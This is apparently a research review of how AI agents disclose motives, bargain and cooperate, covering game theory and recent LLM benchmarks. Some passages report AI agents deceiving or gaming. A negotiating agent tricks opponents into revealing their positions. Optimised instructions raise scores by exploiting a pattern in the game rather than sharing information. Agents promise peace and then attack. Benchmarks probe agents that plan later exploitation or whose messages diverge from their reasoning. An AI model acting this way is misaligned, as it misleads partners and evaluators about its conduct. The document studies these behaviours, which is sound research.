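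People rarely reason that deeply. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, note that human subjects reach a depth of about four at most. They also cite guessing games in which people averaged fewer than two steps and language models trained to reason took about three. *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (2020) presents a game designed to show how badly intuition can mislead people, who may treat a fact as common knowledge when it is known only to a few levels. If both players make this mistake, they cooperate, but if only one does, that player cooperates alone.

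Zhang and Sarkar tested how deeply four language models could reason about an opponent. In one of their games, each player picks a number from 50 to 70 and receives that many points, plus a bonus of 24 for picking exactly 2 less than the other player. The best reply to 70 is 68, the best reply to 68 is 66, and so on, so each number reveals how many steps a player has taken. When the prompt described how deeply the opponent reasoned, the models generally responded at the right depth, up to ten steps. When they had to work this out from 30 of the opponent's past moves, their accuracy fell sharply. They took the wrong number of steps, but chose the right reply at each one. Agents that meet over a network would usually have to work out an opponent's depth from its past moves.

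Tests of nested beliefs are easy to design badly. The question "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks the cake is?" seems to require three levels of reasoning, but if all three watched together as the cake was moved, that one fact answers it. In *Beyond Belief Nesting*, You, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that only 2.5 per cent of the fourth-level questions in one older benchmark relied on four separate events. They wrote 1,000 questions in which every level depends on a different event, and asked four models to answer them without extended reasoning.

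| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92% | 62% | 58.5% | 32.5% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5% | 33% | 42.5% | 16% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5% | 34.5% | 41% | 17% | 16% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60% | 49% | 32.5% | 14.5% | 14% |

With extended reasoning, the average rose to 60.5 per cent at level 4 and 57.9 per cent at level 5. It rose further, to 83.2 and 85.8 per cent at those levels, when the models only recorded who had seen what and an ordinary program worked out the answers. Twenty people, who couldn't reread the stories, scored 58.3 per cent at level 1 and 6.7 per cent at level 4.

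These scores may understate what the models can do. On the stories written as prose, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 34 per cent when it had to write its own answers and 92.4 per cent when it could choose from seven options. The questions also concern definite beliefs about facts such as where an object is, whereas a conditional cooperator has to judge probabilities.

Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, came closer to the situation of A and B. They gave two agents different professions and a list of four words, and asked them to pick the same word without communicating. Two of the words each suited one profession, a third was loosely related to both, and the fourth was a common word related to neither. They varied who knew whose profession, and told each agent exactly what the other knew. For example, if only the first agent knows its partner's profession, both should pick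 the word that suits the partner's profession. If neither knows, they should pick the unrelated word.

Fourteen models played 90 games each. Gemini 3.1 Pro coordinated as expected almost every time, whether both agents knew each other's profession or only one did. When only one knew, most of the other models succeeded in about 20 to 30 per cent of games. When neither knew, almost all models failed unless the prompt told them to think about the other agent's knowledge, and even Gemini struggled. The weaker models often treated their private knowledge as shared. Gemini also wrote the scenarios and classified the reasoning, so an independent check of those classifications would be useful.

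Two agents that both make this error can end up sharing. A learns B's motive and assumes that B knows A's, B does the same, and both reveal. But if B tracks A's knowledge correctly and sees a reason for doubt, B withholds and A gets −1. *Who Knows Who Knows?* (Song, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing whether whole groups of language-model agents can form approximate common knowledge by talking to one another.

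### How much shared knowledge a swap needs

When two conditional cooperators reveal at the same time, knowing each other's motives and knowing that the other knows is not always enough to make sharing an equilibrium. But they do not need common knowledge. Common 0.75-belief in each other's motives is enough with an aversion of 4, and common 0.3-belief is enough with an aversion of 10.

Mutual withholding remains an equilibrium even then, so the agents also need to expect each other to reveal. A can meet both needs with one message that proves its motive and announces that it will reveal, provided that B believes the announcement and A is confident the message will arrive.

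Agents need this shared knowledge mostly because they choose simultaneously, and the need largely disappears if they exchange results in turn. Programs that search for proofs about each other's code also avoid the regress of reasoning about each other's reasoning, through Löb's theorem. Agents that must choose at the same moment without seeing each other's code most need a public record or a reliable message, and both require at least one agent to disclose what it wants.

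## What an agent risks by disclosing its motives

An agent that lets its partner know what it wants may give away more than it intends. Agent A has a reason to share with its partner B if B proves that it will keep an agreement, but A has a reason to demand more if B proves how badly it wants the agreement.

Suppose a trustworthy third party will carry out a swap between A and B, so neither can cheat. A demands a payment from B as part of the deal and walks away if B refuses. A gains 4 points from the swap itself. B also gains 4, unless it has found a substitute for A's result, in which case it gains only 1. A thinks the two cases are equally likely. If A asks for 4, B accepts only if it has no substitute, so A expects to gain ½ × (4 + 4) = 4. If A asks for 1, B accepts in both cases, and A gains 4 + 1 = 5. A therefore asks for 1, and if B has no substitute, B keeps 3 of its 4 points. If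 B had disclosed that it had no substitute, A would have asked for 4 and left it with nothing.

*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) analyses relationships of this kind, in which one party, once it learns what the other would accept, sets terms that leave the other no surplus. The party with private information can end up worse off merely because it can prove what it wants. In the example, a B with a substitute would prove it so that A asks for no more than 1. A can then infer that a B that proves nothing has no substitute, and ask it for 4. Economists call this unraveling. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, note that under a range of conditions unraveling leads agents to act as if everyone had disclosed everything.

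Disclosing that one will keep an agreement is safer but still carries some risk. A conditional cooperator with a stronger aversion to exploiting a fair partner needs to be less sure of its partner before it reveals. A fair partner that goes first needs to know only that B's aversion is above 3. B should keep the exact figure private, because an exploiter could use it to work out how convincing its lies must be. Similarly, an agent that ignores small threats but gives in to large ones should hide the point at which it gives in.

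Luck and d'Inverno's agents need the riskier kind of information. In their library example, the reader has to judge how much the librarian would mind giving up the terminal. If the librarian answered honestly, the reader would learn the smallest offer the librarian would accept.

### When a claim is worth believing

B could claim to have a substitute even if it doesn't have one. *Toward a Theory of Honesty and Trust Among Communicating Autonomous Agents* (Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee, 1993) describes a method in which an agent predicts how each possible message would change the hearer's behaviour, then sends the one it expects to benefit from most, whether true or false. The hearer can model the sender in the same way to judge whether a message is likely to be true.

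Suppose A is now 90 per cent sure that B has no substitute. Asking for 4 brings A an expected 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 points, which is more than the 5 it gets by asking for 1. If B has no substitute, it would keep 3 more points by persuading A that it had one, so it falsely claims to have one. A expects this, so it ignores the claim and asks for 4. If B does have a substitute, it refuses, and the two agents lose a deal worth 5 points between them.

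The method gives a different answer when the agents' interests agree. If there is no race and B tells A that someone has already published a result, A can believe it because B has nothing to gain by lying. Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee conclude that agents should often communicate even when they may not be believed, but that the possibility of disbelief sometimes makes a message useless.

### A limit on honest bargaining

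Better bargaining rules can't fully solve this problem. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied a buyer and a seller who each know what an object is worth to themselves but not to the other. Their result also applies when agent A pays agent B to take over a task. Let v be the task's cost to A, which is the most A would pay to be rid of it, and let c be its cost to B, which is the least B would accept. Each agent knows its own cost but only the range and probabilities of the other's. The two ranges overlap, and any value within them is possible.

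Ideal rules would meet three conditions:

- If one agent reports its cost honestly, the other does best to be honest too.
- Each agent, knowing its own cost, expects to lose nothing by taking part.
- B takes over the task whenever its cost is lower than A's, and only then.

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no rules meet all three conditions unless an outsider contributes money. The proof covers every form of haggling. A broker could reproduce the outcome of any negotiation by asking both agents for their costs and then bargaining for them as they would have done. If an agent could gain by lying to this broker, it could also have gained by bargaining differently itself. The proof therefore only has to consider rules under which the agents report their costs honestly.

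One set of rules that makes agents report their costs honestly needs outside money. A pays the cost that B reports, and B receives the cost that A reports. An agent's own report affects only whether the deal goes ahead, not how much the agent pays or receives, so the agent has no reason to lie. But if A's cost is 0.8 and B's is 0.6, A pays 0.6 and B receives 0.8. Somebody else has to supply the missing 0.2, which is as much as the deal saves.

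In the standard example, each cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that the outsider must then contribute at least 1/6 on average, which equals the agents' average gain if they made every worthwhile deal.

Without a subsidy, the agents could use a split-the-difference auction, in which both name a price at the same time. If A offers at least as much as B asks, B takes over the task for the average of the two prices. Otherwise A does the task itself. But if B asked for exactly its cost, A would do best to offer only two-thirds of its own cost. With a cost of 0.8, A's expected gain would be 0.213 if it offered 0.533 and 0.16 if it offered the full 0.8. B has the same kind of reason to overstate its cost, much as the postmen had reasons to lie about their letters.

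According to *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading*, Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found an equilibrium of this auction in 1983, in which each agent's price is a linear function of its cost:

A offers (2/3)v + 1/12, and B asks (2/3)c + 1/4.

To check A's side, note that B's prices are spread evenly between 1/4 and 11/12. If A raises its offer p by a tiny amount d, the chance of a deal rises by 1.5d, and each extra deal brings A v − p. But A also pays d/2 more in every deal it would have made anyway, and the chance of such a deal is 1.5(p − 1/4). The gain and the loss balance when

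v − p = (p − 1/4)/2,

which gives p = (2/3)v + 1/12. The same reasoning works for B.

The agents make a deal only if A's offer, (2/3)v + 1/12, is at least B's ask, (2/3)c + 1/4, which requires v to exceed c by at least 1/4. If A's cost v is 0.8 and B's cost c is 0.6, A offers 0.62 and B asks 0.65, so A does the task itself, although B could have done it for 0.2 less. If B's cost is 0.4 instead, B asks 0.52 and takes over the task for 0.57.

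In this equilibrium, 44 per cent of worthwhile deals fail, but these are the least valuable, so the agents still get 84 per cent of the possible gain. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no other voluntary rules do better on average in this example. If the agents instead fix a price of 1/2 in advance and each accepts or refuses it, they get 75 per cent. A fixed price gives neither agent a reason to lie, and each discloses only whether its cost is above or below 1/2.

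A and B lose the remaining 16 per cent even if each is certain that the other will keep its word, because knowing that a partner will not defect does not settle the price.

The theorem depends on its assumptions about costs and money. Suppose A's cost is either 0 or 3 and B's is either 1 or 4, with equal chances. A fixed price of 2 then allows every worthwhile deal. Myerson and Satterthwaite point out that this no longer works if every value in between is also possible, even with a small probability. They also assume that an extra unit of money is always worth the same to an agent. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2015) drops this assumption and shows that efficient trade is then generally possible, provided that agents' preferences do not depend too strongly on their private information.

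### Disclosing only to a partner that discloses

Myerson and Satterthwaite's agents can state their costs but can't prove them. Computer programs might be able to, but DiGiovanni and Clifton show that this ability is not always enough to avoid conflict. In one of their examples, country 1 offers to divide a disputed territory with country 2 without knowing whether country 2's army is strong. If country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely, it offers less than a strong country 2 would accept, and they go to war. Country 2 could prove its strength by letting in inspectors. But the inspectors would also discover a weak point in its defences, which country 1 could then attack, so country 2 keeps them out.

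DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is for agents to commit to what they will disclose as well as how they will act. Each agent submits a device, such as a program, that verifiably discloses the agent's private information only if the other agent's device will do the same and follow an agreed plan. Otherwise, the device discloses nothing and punishes the other agent. Country 2 can then let in the inspectors, because country 1 has committed not to attack the weak point.

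Suppose A and B each commit to proving their costs on these terms, and each refuses to deal with an agent that has not made the same commitment. The agent with the lower cost then does the task, and if that is B, A pays B a price halfway between the two costs. If A's cost is 0.8 and B's is 0.6, B does the task for 0.7 and each gains 0.1, whereas in the auction they would have made no deal.

An agent that badly wants a deal may prefer the auction, because it can hide how much it would pay there. If A's cost is 1, A expects to gain 0.25 from conditional disclosure and 0.28 from the auction. A discloses its cost only because B refuses to bargain any other way. B's refusal must be credible, since B would also gain by falling back on an auction once A had refused to disclose.

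DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can achieve any feasible outcome in which each agent expects at least as much as it could get if the others punished it. This includes the efficient outcomes that Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem rules out. The result requires proofs that agents can't fake, devices that bind the agents, and a random signal that they can all act on and nobody can rig.

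A device that cooperates only with particular other devices has the same weakness as a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also adapt Oesterheld's simulating programs, which have a small probability of cooperating (here, disclosing the private information and following the plan) without first simulating their partner. If that probability is 1 per cent, a partner can exploit it by deviating, but can gain at most about 2 per cent of the highest payoff in the game.

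An agent that shows a partner its code may reveal private information that it wants to disclose only conditionally. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that agents put copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies can read each other's full code, but they report only what the agents' devices would do and disclose. If a copy tries to send out anything that the other agent's device has refused to disclose, the box deletes its contents.

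DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that neither current AI systems nor human institutions have the transparency and the ability to make conditional commitments that their theorem requires. They think neural networks could supply parts of their program but leave open how to build it. Two networks from different developers may be unable to verify each other's commitments unless the developers coordinate. Zhu and colleagues object that making agents reveal their strategies or source code may be impractical and lead to incompatible commitments.

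### Proving one fact and hiding the rest

A conditional cooperator would ideally prove that its aversion to exploiting a fair partner is above 3 without disclosing the exact figure or anything else about what it wants. This would be a zero-knowledge proof, the cryptographic term for a proof that reveals only that a statement is true.

Agents could come close to this with fully homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to process data without decrypting them:

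1. A encrypts its code with its own key and sends it to B.
2. B runs a checking program on the encrypted code. The program produces an encrypted answer, either yes or no, with B's digital signature.
3. A decrypts the answer, makes sure that it contains only a yes or a no and the signature, and sends it back.
4. B recognises its own signature, which A could not have forged, and therefore knows that the answer came from its checking program.

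B never reads A's code, but A can't see what B's program is checking. B could check whether A would pay more than 0.5 to be rid of a task, instead of whether A will keep an agreement. If A allows seven such checks, with a different amount each time, B can locate A's cost to within less than 0.01. It would be safer for both agents to agree on the question and for A to prove that it answered only that question.

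An agent could also prove facts about its past. Suppose a public record lists the outcomes of earlier swaps under random labels instead of names. A can prove that a label belongs to it and show that it shared its results in that swap, without revealing its other dealings. But A could then present the ten swaps where it behaved well and leave out the one where it didn't.

Encryption alone doesn't get around Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem. Agents have as much reason to misreport their costs in a secret calculation as in an open auction, so something has to verify what they enter. The check on A's code does this only if that code determines the relevant fact and A will actually run it.

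These methods also need a precise test of whether a program will keep an agreement. A programmer could write one for a short swap program, but nobody has a reliable test for a large neural network, whose motives are not written explicitly in its parameters. Such a test would also be hard to run on a large model because computing on encrypted data is far slower than ordinary computing.

### What language-model agents give away

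In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents, all running on the small model GPT-4o-mini. Each agent negotiated with every other over a lease, a job offer and the price of a chair, for about 120,000 negotiations in all. The lease and the job offer involved several issues, so both agents could gain by trading concessions. The researchers judged the agents on the value they claimed for themselves, the total value they created, the impression they left on the other side and how quickly they reached a deal.

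Another model, GPT-4.5, rated how much each set of instructions emphasised warmth and dominance. Warm agents reached more deals and so earned more points overall in the lease and job negotiations, but they earned fewer points than colder agents in the deals they reached. Dominant agents earned more from the deals they reached but created less value in total.

This pattern would make sense if a friendly manner shows both that an agent is willing to agree and that it wants the deal. But the researchers did not measure what the warm agents disclosed. They also did not assign warmth at random, so other features of the instructions may explain part of the difference.

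The competition offers more direct evidence that disclosure weakens a bargaining position. The agent that claimed the most value tricked its opponents into revealing their positions, then pushed back whenever they offered it worse terms than it knew they would accept. The impression it left ranked in the bottom 4 per cent of the competition.

Before negotiating, the agent with the best combined results analysed its own aims and limits and the other side's likely priorities. Its instructions included safeguards to keep opponents from seeing this analysis. It reached a deal in 81 per cent of its negotiations and ranked in the 99th percentile for creating value, the 93rd for claiming it and the 97th for the impression it left. An agent can therefore hide its limits and still strike many deals that the other side likes. We can't tell from the competition how much of this success came from secrecy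 rather than preparation. Vaccaro and colleagues also studied only single encounters, so a bad reputation couldn't hurt an agent in later negotiations.

In *EnactToM*, Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents know what to tell their teammates. They created 300 household tasks in a simulated 3D home, where each agent has private information, can enter only some rooms and can send few messages. The agents share a goal in every task, but in the mixed-motive half they also have private goals that compete for their time and messages. The researchers kept only tasks that agents could complete when they knew everything.

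Seven models attempted each task three times. On the harder set, no model completed any task all three times, although on average the models correctly answered 45 per cent of direct questions about what their teammates knew. Private goals did not consistently make these tasks harder:

| Model | Success with a shared goal only | Success with private goals too |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 7.6% | 5.6% |
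| Gemini Flash | 3.0% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| o3 | 7.6% | 1.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.0% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 4.5% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7.6% | 9.3% |

These figures are averages over single attempts, with standard errors of about 2 to 4 percentage points, so most of the differences could be due to chance. The researchers counted missing attempts by the last three models as failures. Juneja and colleagues suggest that a private goal may sometimes help by giving a model a clearer plan of its own.

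Some of the agents with private goals announced them at once, which made it easy for their teammates to block them or undo their work. Others pursued a private goal so single-mindedly that they wrecked the joint task. One agent announced a private goal that put it in conflict with its teammates over the state of a fridge, and acted on it without considering how they would respond.

The researchers do not report how often this happened, but they do give figures for the opposite mistake. In 7 of the 40 failures they examined by hand, an agent held back a fact that a teammate needed until the teammate had acted on a wrong guess. In another 8, an agent did its part but never made sure that the teammate who depended on that work knew about it.

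## What language-model agents do when defection pays

Knowing an agent's goals helps its partner only if the agent acts on them. The calculations so far assume that it does, but a language model may be less predictable. It can identify defection as the more rewarding choice and still cooperate, or promise to cooperate and then defect.

### Paying to warn a partner

In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) designed a game in which an agent can pay for information that only its partner needs. The idea comes from the economist Bengt Holmström, who in 1982 studied teams whose members cannot observe one another's effort. Each member bears the burden of their own effort alone but receives only a share of what it produces, so they may not make the effort even if the team would gain.

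In the two-agent version of this Dialogue Moral Hazard Game, each agent has a case, which is a list of options with visible values. One option is secretly unsafe, and only the partner can find out which. The aim is to choose the most valuable safe option. The game has four stages:

1. **Observation.** Each agent reads its own case.
2. **Work.** Each agent either answers a question of its own, which earns 0.35, or queries its partner's case to learn which option there is unsafe, which costs 0.10. It can't do both.
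3. **Note.** An agent that has queried can post an anonymous warning on a board that both agents read.
4. **Final choice.** Each agent reads the board and chooses an option from its own case.

An agent earns 0.15 if its final choice is correct. If both agents choose correctly, they also divide a bonus of 1, of which the agent's share is α. Its payoff is

U = 0.35L + 0.15F + αT − kQ,

where k is the cost of a query. L is 1 if the agent answers its own question correctly, F is 1 if its final choice is correct, T is 1 if both final choices are correct, and Q is 1 if it queries. Otherwise each is 0.

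If the agents split the bonus equally, and always pass on and follow warnings, their payoffs are:

| | B queries | B answers its own question |
|---|---|---|
| A queries | 0.55, 0.55 | −0.10, 0.50 |
| A answers its own question | 0.50, −0.10 | 0.35, 0.35 |

This is a riskier assurance game than the one between conditional cooperators. A should query only if it is at least 90 per cent sure that B will too. If a query costs between 0.15 and 0.30, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. At 0.20, for example, two agents that query get 0.45 each, but an agent that leaves the querying to its partner gets 0.50. Above 0.30, both agents do better if neither queries.

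### The predicted switching point

To study one agent's incentives separately, Malenfant replaced its partner with a script that always queried and always followed warnings. The agent's own final choice is then correct whatever it does, but the team earns the bonus only if the agent queries. It gets 0.15 + α − k by querying and 0.15 + 0.35 by answering its own question. Querying therefore pays if

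α > 0.35 + k.

At a cost of 0.10, the agent needs more than 45 per cent of the bonus to gain from querying. With a smaller share it loses, although the pair still gains at least 0.4 at every cost that Malenfant tested.

Five models each made 3,015 decisions across nine costs and a range of shares. They also answered 1,005 questions about which action had the higher payoff. Four models answered all of them correctly, and Nemotron-3 Ultra answered 99.7 per cent correctly. For three models, Malenfant could estimate the share at which they began to query more than half the time and compare it with the predicted share.

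| Model | Average error in switching share | Queries when this loses 0.05 | Queries when both actions pay the same | Queries when this gains 0.05 | Queries in all losing cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.013 | 0% | 68.9% | 100% | 0% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.024 | 0% | 2.7% | 99.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.030 | 14.8% | 100% | 100% | 46.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | No switch | 66.9% | 79.3% | 99.3% | 70.2% |
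| Fable 5 | No switch | 99.8% | 100% | 100% | 97.9% |

The design separates three things that a simple cooperation rate would combine. The questions test whether a model understands the payoffs, the changing costs and shares test whether it responds to incentives, and the cases where querying loses test whether it will help at its own expense. Fable 5 queried even when it recognized that doing so was a loss. Sol was able to query but did so only when it would not lose by it.

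Opus 4.8 is harder to describe because it queried more often when querying lost it more. It queried in 14.8 per cent of decisions when the loss was 0.05, but in about 59 per cent when the loss was larger. An agent with a fixed concern for its partner would do the opposite, accepting small losses and refusing large ones. The partner gains more when Opus's share of the bonus is smaller, but not enough to explain the pattern. If querying is free, cutting Opus's share from 30 per cent to nothing raises its loss from 0.05 to 0.35, while the partner's part of the bonus rises only from 0.7 to 1.

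The models also gave a one-line reason for each choice. In a typical example, Fable wrote that querying would lose it 0.05 and added: "I will not trade safety of the linked case for a tiny private gain." Sol and Nemotron usually just compared the two payoffs. Malenfant treats these lines as evidence of the rules the models state, and warns that they don't identify what caused the choices. The prompt also asked the models to check safety or format in every line, which may have led some to consider safety when they otherwise wouldn't have.

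When querying paid, all five models queried in more than 99 per cent of decisions. This supports the view that good rules make motives irrelevant, because a large enough share of the bonus led every model to query. When querying did not pay, the models behaved very differently from one another, despite facing and understanding the same payoffs. A partner would then need to know a model's motives, or at least which model it was dealing with.

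Even a well-informed authority can't always give every agent a large enough share. The shares add up to 1, so if both agents are to query, one must accept half or less. Half is enough only if a query costs no more than 0.15. At a cost of 0.20, each would need 55 per cent. Holmström proved more broadly that if effort is hidden and a team must divide exactly what it produces, no method of division will generally get everyone to make the effort that is best for the team. The team may need monitoring, penalties or an outsider who can absorb gains and losses.

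### The same models without a script

In the full game, with the same model playing both agents and a query cost of 0.10, Sol queried every time, Opus 90 per cent of the time, Muse 51 per cent, Nemotron 44 per cent and Fable 27 per cent. Sol's pairs always earned the bonus, while Fable's never did. Fable also shared very little of what it learned, and useful information reached a partner in 2.2 per cent of cases.

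Fable's willingness to help a scripted partner therefore did not predict what it would do in the full game, possibly because the script guaranteed that a query would help, whereas a real partner might not query or might ignore the warning. Answers in the wrong format, which appeared in about half of Fable's games, may also have contributed. A conditional cooperator that must be 75 per cent sure of its partner would share if it relied on Fable's 97.9 per cent in the first experiment, but withhold if it relied on the 27 per cent in the second.

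Sol changed in the other direction. It had never given up even 0.05 for a scripted partner, but in the full game it queried 98.9 per cent of the time at a cost of 0.15 and 70 per cent at 0.30. Between these costs the game is a prisoner's dilemma, so a selfish agent that took its partner's choice as fixed would not query. Sol's rate fell to 4.4 per cent only at a cost of 0.40, when querying would leave the pair worse off. Opus's rate fell more gradually, from 87 per cent at 0.15 to 46 per cent at 0.30 and 13 per cent at 0.40.

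This result favours the view that agents should share a goal or a design. Malenfant scores the full game by the agents' average payoff, and the models may have treated that average as a common goal. Or each model may have expected its partner to reason as it did. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Agents need more confidence in one another in larger groups. In a group of ten, each agent can query only the next agent's case, and all ten must choose correctly to earn the bonus. An agent should therefore query only if it is 98.8 per cent sure that each of the others will choose correctly. Opus's rate of correct choices fell from 90 per cent in pairs to 15 per cent in groups of ten. Sol's fell only to 96 per cent, but because a single mistake lost the bonus, its groups earned it in 69 per cent of games.

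### Success without cooperation

Malenfant also used an automatic method to rewrite the models' instructions and raise their scores. With the new instructions, the share of games in which Muse's pairs earned the bonus rose from 22 to 100 per cent, but their rate of querying fell from 51 to 0.3 per cent. In the original game, the unsafe option is always the one with the highest visible value. The new instructions were to choose the second-highest, so the model no longer needed a warning. Muse's success rate fell to 12.5 per cent when Malenfant removed this pattern from the game, and to zero when he made the lowest-valued option unsafe.

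Opus reached 100 per cent with three different sets of instructions. With one set, it queried every time and kept succeeding when the pattern changed. With the other two, it almost never queried and failed as Muse did. A partner that looked only at past results could not have told these versions apart.

A second method, CREDIT, credited a query only if it improved the outcome across games that looked identical but had different unsafe options. Muse and Opus then queried, passed on the warning and succeeded every time, whichever option was unsafe. Designers can therefore train agents to share information rather than guess, but only if they measure the sharing directly.

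### Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts compared

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the rival views directly against each other. It put six models through four games, first without and then with several arrangements that can make cooperation rational. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. Each model played with every combination of the others, and the prompt told each to maximise its own points.

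One game was the prisoner's dilemma. Another was the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, both players receive the lower one, but the player who named it gets 2 extra and the other loses 2. Each therefore has a reason to undercut the other until both name 2. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest with another, who can share the proceeds or keep them. In the public goods game, three players decide whether to contribute to a fund that benefits all of them.

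The arrangements worked as follows:

- **Repetition.** The same players met again with a probability of 80 per cent after each round and could see the last three rounds. In this prisoner's dilemma, a probability of 50 per cent is enough to make cooperation rational between agents that punish defection permanently.
- **Reputation.** Players changed partners every round but could see their new partner's recent record. In a fuller version, they could also see the records of that partner's earlier partners.
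- **Mediation.** Players could let a mediator choose for them. In the prisoner's dilemma, a good mediator cooperates if both players delegate and defects on behalf of a player that delegates alone. A player that would otherwise defect then loses nothing by delegating.
- **Contracts.** Players could agree on payments that depended on their actions.

A contract can solve the running example without an outside fine. Suppose A and B agree that if only one of them reveals, the one that withholds must pay the other 4. The agent that withholds then gets 5 instead of 9, and its partner gets 3 instead of −1. Each agent now does better by revealing whatever the other does. It gets 6 rather than 5 if the other reveals, and 3 rather than 2 if the other withholds.

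The agents proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use. The table gives their average payoff on a scale where universal defection is 0 per cent and universal cooperation is 100 per cent. The last column shows the result for a simulated population in which higher-scoring models gradually replaced lower-scoring ones.

| Arrangement | All models equally common | After selection |
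|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2% | 2.1% |
| Reputation, fuller records | 22.7% | Not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32.1% | Not calculated |
| Repetition | 58.7% | 99.2% |
| Mediation | 69.5% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80.1% | 99.9% |

Without any arrangement to support cooperation, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost all the time, as the payoffs would predict. With contracts or mediators, the same models mostly cooperated. According to GPT-5.2's classification of their written reasoning, their most common reasons were still their own payoff and what rational players would do.

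These results favour good rules and, to a lesser extent, repeated interaction. The order of the top three arrangements is less certain than their advantage over having none, because scores varied widely between games. The three were almost equal after selection, but selection acted only on these six models, and nobody had built any of them to exploit the others. Axelrod's simulations of tit for tat met a similar objection.

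Reputation failed in ways that the theory did not predict. Tewolde and colleagues prove that all the arrangements can support full cooperation. For reputation, the proof requires that future rounds be likely enough and records detailed enough. But models cooperated less when records were fuller, even though fuller records show whether a partner defected out of greed or to punish someone else. They also cooperated less when another round was more likely, which should have made a good reputation more valuable. They even cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record. In 58 per cent of cases their reasoning mentioned uncertainty about what others intended, so they seemed unable to learn what they needed from a partner's record.

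Mediation and contracts had weaknesses too. GPT-4o and Qwen often refused to delegate to the chosen mediator, and the mediators GPT-4o proposed were likely to fail in the traveller's dilemma and the public goods game. Most models struggled to write a working contract for the trust game. Claude wrote better ones, but it was sometimes too generous when contracts were available, and it averaged only 56 per cent. Gemini without reasoning averaged 114 per cent. It could get more than universal cooperation would have given it because contracts can move points between players.

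The program running the games enforced the mediators' choices and the contracts automatically, as in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues. Tewolde and colleagues did not test readable programs. They also told every model to be selfish, so they could not test whether knowing that a partner had better motives would help.

### Messages, known endings and a third player

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) studies a simpler form of defection. In each period, two agents simultaneously choose to attack or do nothing, and any attack ends the game. From best to worst, the outcomes for an agent are attacking alone, mutual peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini each played 20 games under each of four conditions. Every game lasted at most ten periods, but the agents knew this in only one condition.

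| Condition | Games that ended in conflict | Average peaceful periods before an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length, no messages | 65% | 0.02 |
| A third agent | 81.3% | 0.5 |
| A known length of ten periods | 100% | 1.7 |
| Public messages | 42.5% | 0.03 |

When agents knew how long the game would last, they explicitly reasoned backwards from the last period and peace always broke down, which supports one part of the theory of repeated games. But peace broke down early, whereas Kreps and his co-authors had shown that a small doubt about a partner's motives can preserve cooperation until near the end. The agents either had no such doubt or did not act on it. With a third agent, they reasoned more often about their own vulnerability and about striking first.

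The messages were not binding, so an agent could promise peace and attack anyway. Chupilkin attributes their effect to signalling and reciprocity, but the timing suggests another cause as well. Each agent chose its action and wrote its message at the same time, and its partner could read the message only in the next period. Nearly all the attacks came in the first period, before any agent had read a message. The reduction in conflict must therefore have come mostly from the prospect of talking, or from the mention of messages in the prompt, rather than from what the partner said.

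Agents that got through the first period peacefully hardly ever attacked later, but agents that could not exchange messages did so just as rarely, so the later peace does not show that agents kept their promises. The remaining attacks in the games with messages were more often one-sided, so an agent that hoped for peace was more likely to be the only one holding back. These findings give little support to the idea that stated intentions are enough for agents to trust one another.

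### What agents write and what they do

*M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared actions, written reasoning and messages more systematically. Eleven models and 50 people played 24 games, ranging from a single prisoner's dilemma to games with hidden roles and private information. Each game had a silent version and one in which players could talk. The researchers wanted to detect agents that cooperate for several rounds while planning to exploit their partner later, because a cooperation rate alone would miss them.

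They scored actions by fixed rules and had another language model judge the reasoning and messages. The scores below, out of 100, are averages for the most complex games.

| Player | Actions | Written reasoning | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 86.2 | 85.8 | 83.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.5 | 84.7 | 86.8 |
| GPT-5 pro | 82.2 | 92.0 | 66.8 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 81.5 | 90.0 | 67.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale | 78.2 | 94.0 | 58.0 |
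| People | 80.7 | 77.5 | 84.7 |

Models built for long reasoning scored highest for their reasoning but much lower for their messages. A partner that saw only such a model's messages would poorly understand the reasoning behind its moves. This is a problem for the view that agents must know each other's motives, at least if they have to learn them through conversation.

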